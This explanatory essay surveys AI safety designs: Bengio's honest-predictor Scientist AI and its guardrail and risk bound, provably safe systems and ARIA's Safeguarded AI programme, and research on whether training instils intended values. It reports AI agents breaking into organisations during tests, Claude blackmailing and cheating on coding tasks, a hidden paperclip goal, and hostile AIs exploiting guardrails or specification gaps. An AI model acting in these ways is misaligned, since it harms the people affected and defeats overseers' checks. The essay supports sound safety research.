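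The system can then answer questions about facts rather than about what people say. A language model trained on ordinary text gives roughly the answer that some person would give. If the internet filled with statements that the Earth is flat, such a model would become more likely to repeat them, while a system trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

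In some subjects, such as history and psychology, very few records count as facts. The design therefore treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable. When a record states that somebody asserted X, the system must also estimate the probability that X is true, because that is one possible explanation for the assertion. Other explanations might be that the person was mistaken or was selling something.

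Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the mathematical version. Their predictor takes a statement and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Engineers train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability left after combining some initial beliefs with all the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

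Suppose the statement that a herbal supplement cures colds starts with a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The data contains a thousand advertisements saying that it works. Sellers would have written them whether or not it did, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The data also contains a clinical trial that found no benefit. If that result had a 10 percent chance of occurring with an effective supplement and a 90 percent chance with a useless one, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 percent.

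Bengio and his team call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on its initial beliefs and the evidence, not on how anyone will use those answers. Honest answers can still be wrong. If nobody has recorded that a chemical is poisonous, the predictor may give a low probability that it is.

A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and chains of reasoning for the predictor to assess. For a mathematical conjecture, it might sketch a proof, and the predictor would estimate the probability that each step is correct. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the predictor has to be neutral. Similarly, a court can tolerate a cunning advocate if the judge is impartial and discerning enough not to be fooled.

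### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose engineers train an AI to forecast bank failures by publishing its forecasts and rewarding it when they come true. Alarming forecasts make customers withdraw their money, so the AI might learn to score well by causing the failures it predicts.

LawZero's consequence-invariant training removes this reward. The engineers fix the dataset in advance, and no adjustment to the network may depend on what its predictions cause. They may not choose between saved versions of the network by checking which one forecast best after release. They can add later events to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, but the predictor that influenced those events gets no reward for doing so.

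The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, and it has to, because its forecasts about banks would otherwise be wrong. The rule forbids selecting a predictor on the grounds that people like those consequences.

Bengio and his team also state the requirement as a symmetry. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. The rules are the same in both directions, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two sides as mirror images. If it pushes the number up at −2, it must push it down equally hard at 2. A predictor that pushed the number towards 5 from everywhere would have to push up at both, which the symmetry rules out. But a predictor that pulls the number towards 0 satisfies the symmetry. The protection therefore covers only goals that break some symmetry in the situation,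 and the real world has few symmetries as clean as this one. Bengio and his team concede that the formal requirement is strong and hard to check by watching what a system does.

Even with the right training, a forecast can make itself true. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing this week if customers stay calm and a 90 percent chance if they panic. They will panic if the system publishes any forecast above 20 percent. Before publishing a forecast q, the system should check that

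q = probability of failure if the system publishes q

Both 5 percent and 90 percent pass this check, so accuracy can't decide between them. If the predictor made the choice, it would have power over the bank. The solution is to ask it only hypothetical questions that have a single correct answer, such as "What would the chance of failure be if you published 5 percent?" A separate program, which people can read and audit, then chooses what to publish. That program could be designed to publish the less harmful of two consistent forecasts, which here is 5 percent.

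The idea comes from research on oracles. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody read its answer, so that it could gain nothing by influencing readers. The hypothetical questions are hard to answer because the predictor must know what would follow from forecasts that nobody published. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering them correctly an open problem.

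### The guardrail

A predictor with no goals can still help a poisoner, so the design puts a guardrail between the predictor and its users, which also runs on the predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether following certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the user sees the answer and if the user does not. Releasing the answer has an estimated 30 percent chance of causing harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

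The comparison uses odds. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, releasing the answer would raise the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42-fold. A rise from one in a million to 42 in a million is also about 42-fold, so a limit on this ratio can catch an answer that greatly increases a rare danger.

People have to choose which harms the guardrail should prevent, but they can describe them in ordinary language. Bengio contrasts this with designs that need a mathematical formula for harm, which he considers essentially impossible to write for matters involving people and society. If a description has several plausible meanings, an honest predictor should consider them all, and the guardrail should then refuse more often. The method assumes that refusing is safe, which is reasonable for questions about toxins, but a hospital alarm system needs a different default.

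LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This fairly describes the training, where both depend on getting close to the posterior, but it describes the finished product less well, because each cautious refusal leaves a user without an answer.

### The 2026 bound

Training starts from a network with random internal numbers, and chance also affects how the network develops. The same procedure could therefore produce many different predictors. Bengio and his team call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set limit. The harm might be that the system escapes human oversight or concentrates economic power in one company. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

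probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of the two factors group all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, so the predictors in each band are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a band.

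The proof takes only a few lines. Whichever band a trained predictor ends up in, at most C_bad × R_shell of the predictors that training puts there are dangerous. An average over all the bands can't exceed that figure either. With invented numbers, the bound looks like this:

| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
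| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 (no guarantee) |

Like the counting argument about harmful goals, the bound multiplies a starting share by the effect of training, but here the counting is supposed to be reassuring.

The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and his team imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same point with the game of Go. If about one move in 100 is good, the chance of playing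 100 good moves at random is 10^−200.

Almost all of this reassurance comes from assuming that the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has a single flaw that makes it rate any soothing reply as safe. It will make all 10,000 errors at once, and R_shell will be around one in 10,000. With a C_bad of 1,000, the limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor is then 10 percent. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, and the chatbot calculation is meant only to give a sense of scale. According to its appendix, the rarity could also disappear if harmful errors coincide with errors that are common among equally accurate networks.

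C_bad is even harder to estimate. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward causing harm, so any increase in the dangerous share would have to be accidental. But such an accident is easy to imagine, because training favours networks that use simple shortcuts, such as "soothing means safe". The paper argues that C_bad should be small and makes this a requirement of the theorem, but doesn't prove it for any real training method.

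Researchers could test these claims by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would prove little, because nobody can inspect billions of networks. Ordinary sampling would also hardly ever produce a network from the most important accuracy bands, because random networks are almost never accurate.

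| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior satisfies the symmetry condition | Proved from the paper's definitions |
| The bound follows if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| R_shell is tiny for the harms people care about | Argued informally |
| Training keeps C_bad small | Argued informally |
| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| Statements in the data keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed |
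| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The final assumption is riskier than it seems because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose it blocks any answer that doubles the odds of a harm, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the odds by 1 percent. If the effects multiply, the odds rise about 21,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm becomes about 2 percent. According to the paper, designers must check for this separately, for instance by capping the total risk from all the system's answers.

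Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a weaker result in the paper's appendix. If the predictor gets ever closer to the posterior as computing power grows, the guarded system eventually becomes as safe as the guarded posterior. But the result doesn't show how safe the system is at any particular amount of computing power.

### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A network trained only to predict might still develop an internal part that pursues a goal. It could answer nearly every question accurately and give false answers only where they served that goal. Bengio and his team reply that either the network's goal would show in the explanations it relies on, or the network would have to make many coordinated errors about safety. The training score penalizes those errors, and networks that make them should be rare.

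The penalty may be small. Suppose 1 percent of the training questions are about safety, and the network answers one in 10,000 of those falsely. That is one false answer per million training questions, which would hardly change its average score. The defence therefore depends mainly on such networks being rare, which again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

The posterior itself might also be a problem if the best explanation of the data involved a malicious agent hidden behind the data. The team answers that a predictor can describe such an agent without becoming one. An honest predictor that assigned a high probability to such an agent would forecast the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would refuse more often.

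A related difficulty is getting a system to report everything it has worked out. Christiano and two colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Bengio offered a partial solution in his 2025 talk. He treats the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be right, although it may label a statement unknown when it has worked out the answer. That is enough for a guardrail, which can refuse whenever the answer is unknown.

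Future harm is rarely certain, so the guardrail needs probabilities as well as confident answers. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself, such as whether the posterior probability of an accident lies between 0.90 and 0.95. This question has a definite answer even when the accident is uncertain, and a powerful enough system could calculate it.

These arguments apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. A real predictor can still be confidently wrong about unusual questions, and the 2026 paper concedes that such a predictor may hold knowledge it cannot put into words. When asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden variables would drift. "Harm", for example, might come to mean "harm that somebody reported". The two meanings would agree in almost every record, because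 unreported harm leaves few traces. The guardrail would then approve a plan that harmed people without their ever finding out.

Bengio's team expects the training data to prevent most such drift in meaning, because a word's meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions at once. The team also suggests testing whether the predictor gives consistent answers when researchers reword a question. This test would catch a confused meaning but could miss one that is coherent and wrong.

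### Who sorts the records

The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Even the boundary between facts and claims is unsettled. LawZero's public explanation lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but the paper reserves factual records for direct measurements, program outputs and proofs, and treats published scientific theories as claims. By that rule, the data should record the statement about smoking as something that doctors have said.

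The stricter rule is safer because an error recorded as a fact can mislead the predictor directly. If the error is recorded as a claim, the predictor also considers other explanations for it. When an audience member at Bengio's talk worried that attackers would plant false records, Bengio answered that the system would accept only well-established facts as facts and store everything else with its source. This limits the damage from a false web page, but attackers could still target the program that sorts facts from claims. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that existing language models could label most of the data with some human oversight, and Bengio said this was the plan. The first versions may therefore inherit some mistakes from the models they are meant to replace.

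Some critics object that sorted text can't replace experiments, because observation alone often can't show what causes what. For example, people who take vitamins may be healthier because vitamins work or because healthy people buy them. This objection would be decisive if the data contained only correlations, but the data also includes the results of millions of experiments. Where two theories fit all the evidence equally well, the predictor is supposed to give weight to both without trying to find out which is right. People can then use its predictions to decide which experiment to run next. This may be slower than letting an AI agent run its own experiments, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the agent.

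### Misuse

The bound covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and his team exclude harm from people who misuse an honest predictor, from honest mistakes, and from interactions among predictors.

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might make a public version safe enough. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. The toxin question satisfies both restrictions because it asks whether a set of steps would work, so only the guardrail stops it. Someone with a copy of the system could remove the guardrail, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could tell it to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly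 because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Wiblin says that, at least until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was simply that people want agents. Bengio's team warned in 2025 that a user could also turn the predictor into an agent.

Bengio now wants to do this deliberately. A separate program would propose actions and use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and a guardrail would check them for harm. This has the same danger as LeCun's planner, because a search through many plans tends to find the ones whose harm the system underestimates. Bengio accepts that a separately trained agent could learn to exploit a guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training.

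His remedy is to train both together, as one network that answers two kinds of question. The network would also estimate how uncertain its answers are, and engineers would keep the agent from optimizing too hard wherever the guardrail's uncertainty was high. This should help when the guardrail is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is high, but not in the worst case, when it confidently rates a harmful plan as safe.

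Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics gives the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. The 2026 paper does not prove this, and it leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor out of its scope. LawZero describes agents as a current research direction. The paper also warns that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. Companies now train their agents largely through that kind of feedback, so Bengio's agent would have to match theirs without it.

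Outside assessments are mixed. According to Wiblin, critics argue that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety*, a 2026 paper on how to combine safety methods, is more favourable, but it treats the design as only one safeguard among several. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and other, partly independent controls also check the proposal. A guardrail used this way can be valuable even if the bound proves useless, because it only has to catch some of what the other controls miss.

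So far the evidence for Scientist AI is theoretical, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article in a Canadian magazine, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

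Bengio expects the early versions to be rough and says the mathematics probably won't apply to them, because they won't meet all its conditions. One condition is that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, though the paper suggests fine-tuning one as an experiment. If the result were more honest than ordinary models of the same size, that would be good evidence for contextualization and the new training objective, but it would provide little evidence about C_bad or R_shell, which describe a network that starts from random numbers.

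## Systems proved safe against a written specification

The bound on Scientist AI depends on how training shapes a predictor, and nobody can yet prove much about that. Another way to get a guarantee is to check what the AI produces, however it was trained. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI. Engineers write a world model and a specification, and a verifier uses them to prove that the AI's output is safe or to put an upper bound on the probability that it isn't. LeCun's planner also checks plans against written limits, but his design doesn't require a proof.

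### A tank that must not burst

Suppose a factory stores gas in a tank that could burst at 10 bar, about ten times normal air pressure. Once a second, a controller reads the pressure and opens or closes the inlet. The specification is that the pressure stays below 10 bar at all times. The world model consists of four assumptions:

1. The pressure starts at or below 9.8 bar.
2. The sensor's reading is within 0.2 bar of the true pressure.
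3. With the inlet open, the pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar in a second.
4. With the inlet closed, the pressure doesn't rise.

The controller opens the inlet only when the reading is 9.2 bar or less. The true pressure is then at most 9.2 + 0.2 = 9.4 bar, so a second later it is at most 9.4 + 0.4 = 9.8 bar. At any higher reading, the inlet stays closed and the pressure doesn't rise. So if the pressure is at most 9.8 bar at the start of a second, it is still at most 9.8 bar at the end of that second and of every second after it.

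This proof covers every rate at which the factory might use the gas and every pattern of small sensor errors, as long as the assumptions hold, and it does so without predicting the pressure. Testing could not cover all of those cases.

If frost blocks the pipe to the sensor and the reading sticks at 8.5 bar, the controller leaves the inlet open. At the maximum filling rate, the pressure passes 10 bar within four seconds. The controller has followed its rule and the proof contains no mistake, but the second assumption is false. A fire beside the tank would make the fourth assumption false by heating the gas while the inlet was closed.

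Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. For example, the readings from two accurate sensors can't differ by more than 0.4 bar, so the monitor would close the inlet if the gap were larger. If each sensor fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day once in a million days. But the failures may not be independent, since a hard frost could block both pipes at once.

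*AI Safety* describes a similar case from 2026, in which AI agents broke into three real organisations during external cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Even a valid proof that nothing could escape from a sealed network would not have protected those organisations, because the network was not sealed.

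Engineers can include doubt about the world model in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues do this with the same formula that LeCun applies to errors in long answers from language models. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller with a safety proof for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The tank's controller takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so even a tiny ε matters:

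| Chance that the model is wrong in any second | Guaranteed chance of a safe year |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 96.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.997% |

Engineers can't prove the value of ε. For a gas tank, they could estimate it from long experience with sensors and valves, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing. They have no such experience with a machine more capable than any before it.

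### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the plan

The only fact the tank proof uses about the controller is that it never opens the inlet at a reading above 9.2 bar. A few lines of code could enforce this rule by blocking any forbidden command. The rest of the program could be a large neural network trained to save electricity, or it could be written by an AI hostile to its owners. The engineers can therefore use a program the AI writes even if they assume the worst about its values.

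More complicated plans need longer proofs, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro, who made the early case for instrumental convergence, note that a 300-line program can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. They would let an AI write programs and proofs but never the checker. They argue that an AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is.

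Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends this idea to most of the world's dangerous equipment. It relies on George Necula's 1998 idea of proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI chips would run only such programs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would work only after a similar check. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify, so they would use the networks to discover methods and then turn those methods into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which his team's software analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The team then proved the program correct for all numbers, including those outside the training examples.

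Tegmark and Omohundro call proving systems safe against a written specification the only path to controllable AI of human level or beyond. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is correct in principle, because one could check the states one by one. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find, and it would cover only the computer, not the people and machines around it.

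A hostile AI could also still choose among the plans that pass the check. At the tank, it could write a controller that opened and closed the inlet valve every second whenever the reading was low enough. This would satisfy the specification until the valve wore out and stuck open, making the fourth assumption false. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the system to stay within the conditions where the model is accurate. Here, that could mean limiting valve movements per day, but somebody would have to think of that limit.

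Dalrymple describes a stricter remedy in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People would keep the AI in a sealed system and give it only problems with a single correct answer. To get a design for a face mask, they would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until the AI could prove that only one design was best. The AI would then have no room to hide anything in its answer. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP, but companies would have a strong incentive to use AI less safely for other work.

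Hardware checks also protect people only from AI that runs on the checked hardware. A commenter on the critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* suggested that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI was potentially a huge problem, and said his long-term designs required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

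### What nobody can yet write down

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs cannot protect against the threats people worry about most, because of the gap between model and world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

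Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson answers that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critical talk, compares meeting the demand to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

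One commenter thought Dickson had attacked an inflated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which engineers could specify with a list of forbidden sequences. This is far more achievable and would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but it would not stop a new virus that was missing from the list. However, Tegmark and Omohundro did make the broader claim that Dickson attacked.

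Dalrymple would now rather prove that a factory's robots can make only protective masks than prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. He also says critics mistake a world model for a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 percent, much as the tank proof bounds the pressure without predicting it. He thinks building such a model of the Earth could take many thousands of scientists, or even hundreds of thousands, working with AI.

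People are also hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a conservative model that covers everything a person might do, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The tank proof treats the factory's use of gas this way. Covering every case makes the guarantee stronger but the machine less useful. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could hardly drive past a crowded pavement.

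Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI becomes powerful enough to carry out complicated plans against humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because such an AI would need to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the machine might try. The AI's world model could also be a neural network that no human can audit.

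Specifying harm may be an even harder problem. A commenter who likes proof-carrying code pointed out that proving a program can withstand attack is very different from proving that it can't damage anything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach and of everything that counts as damage to it. Harm is even harder to specify outside software, because software's behaviour is exact.

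Even a perfect proof applies only to the machine it describes. A buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesizer has the circuits described in the proof, and a chatbot's user can't see the computer at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Dickson expects that continuous inspection would still be necessary and that AI companies would be unlikely to allow it.

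Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires people to write them down. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption about a valve, but the assumption may still be false.

### How far cheaper proofs help

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing code that met a specification and proving that it did. The best result they could cite came from a 2022 Meta system, which proved 82.6 percent of the theorems in a Metamath collection. People had already proved those theorems. AI has since gone far beyond that. Scott Aaronson reported in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient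 calculation. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

But mathematicians had already stated VP ≠ VNP exactly, and it isn't about the physical world, so the AI systems had a finished specification and needed no world model. Neither a specification nor a world model exists for "this chatbot will not harm people". If writing them takes half the effort of verifying a system, proofs that took no effort would at most double the speed of verification, and they wouldn't help if nobody knows how to write the specification and world model.

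A specification can leave out something essential. If a sorting program is required only to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and an AI could easily prove that it does. Programmers know to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how many such additions a definition of harm would need, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an approximate definition may stop working once a strong planner optimizes against it.

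Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme, accepts in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the bottleneck has moved to the specification. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. Her programme funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. An AI that pointed out the empty list would save a programmer from a bad specification, and people usually find it easier to judge such a case than to think of it. But a hostile AI could leave out the cases that mattered.

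Now that proofs are easier to produce, people who already have a good specification can hope to verify systems that were once too large. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker gives an AI feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because the AI must show that its code is right in all cases.

### The British programme changes course

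ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme aimed to show that AI could help run systems such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its actions.

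In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It then dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

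Cybersecurity suits formal proof because the environment is mostly software and people can state many of the requirements exactly. An earlier American programme tested seL4, an operating system core that has been proved correct, in real machines including a crewed helicopter. seL4 held up against sustained attacks by professional testers. The work took enormous human effort, which AI may now reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

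ARIA has since given eight projects £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA plans to have a separate team attack each verified system, which is a good way to find faults outside the model. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article about the funding, suggests verifying the proof checkers too, because their reliability matters more when AI produces large numbers of proofs.

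The work on physical systems is less advanced. Dalrymple said in the podcast interview that the world-modelling research was still all theory, with useful tools due at the end of 2027. He still considers his original scheme technically possible, but he no longer expects rival companies and governments to adopt it. He now thinks some AI will go rogue, and hopes that many well-behaved AIs will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and defend against the rogue AI. This new plan needs many AIs with good values, whereas the original scheme was meant to work whatever the AI wanted.

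## Whether training gives models the values intended

Dalrymple's new plan needs many AIs with good values, and for now those values have to come from training. No company has proved that a leading language model meets a specification of safe behaviour. Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, train the model, and then test it to find out how it behaves.

### Characters learned from text

A text predictor has to represent what each speaker believes and wants in order to continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns through this process to simulate a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and refine that character by strengthening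 the answers they like. On this account, someone chatting with Claude is talking to the character, and the network behind it is more like an author.

The account also predicts what a model will learn from a training example. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic suggest asking what sort of person would give that answer in that situation, because training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that person. They compare this to raising a child, who becomes a bully if praised for bullying but an actor if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

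Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd model outputs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded this. The model probably learned the goal from the many discussions of AI takeover that use Bostrom's paperclip example.

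If so, what people write about AI should affect how AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For two more, they added invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only one of them.

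| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent is the most informative result, because the model could not have copied those answers from the added documents. The difference also remained after all the models were trained in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When then prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The added documents lowered scores on standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

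A small change to the text shifted these models' choices a lot and their abilities very little, roughly as one would expect if intelligence and values are separable. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and the effects were not always in the expected direction. After the further training, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

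Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might work like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Or it might be more like an alien creature that plays the character for reasons nobody understands, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares think. Giving the assistant a good character would be enough to make it safe in the first case, but in the second the character could hide the network's own aims.

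### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training shapes an AI much as natural selection shaped animals. Selection favoured animals that left more descendants. It produced people who love ice cream and peacocks with enormous tails, and nobody who knew only the rule of selection could have predicted either. In their account, training selects for behaviour that earns reward and produces a mix of drives that happened to earn reward at the time. They argue that when the AI becomes powerful, it will satisfy those drives in ways nobody foresaw, much as people invented ice cream once they could. They call the resulting preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

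Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution is much less precise than training. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a network, directly adjusts all the network's internal numbers. Evolution is therefore like training a program that then trains its own network, and quirks in the result should not be surprising.

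They think upbringing is a better comparison. Someone raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very likely think so too.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until quite recently. A language model has learned what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before anyone starts training it to be honest and helpful. It may not be motivated by those concepts, but training can at least make use of them.

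These replies considerably weaken the comparison as a forecast. They show less about whether training will succeed, because fine control only makes a model fit its reward more closely. If raters prefer flattery to the truth, gradient descent will produce a model that is very good at flattery. Parents face a similar problem. A child who sincerely condemns moneylending and one who has only learned to say so will get the same approval, and the parents find out whether the child meant it when the child grows up and is free to lend money.

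Yudkowsky and Soares also list incidents that they think fit their theory. Claude blackmailed a supervisor in a test, an earlier Claude regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are recognizably human and rare. They are right that antisemitism is a strange example of an alien drive, and the persona account explains it better. But this is only partly reassuring, because a machine with superhuman abilities and a human tyrant's character would also be a disaster.

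### Strange motives and safe actions

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks the motives of trained AIs may well be strange. He accepts that a superintelligence that reshaped the whole future around slightly wrong values would leave a world people found almost worthless. But he denies that an AI has to be that kind of agent to be useful. He wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue, and for that, what an AI refuses to do matters more than what future it would prefer.

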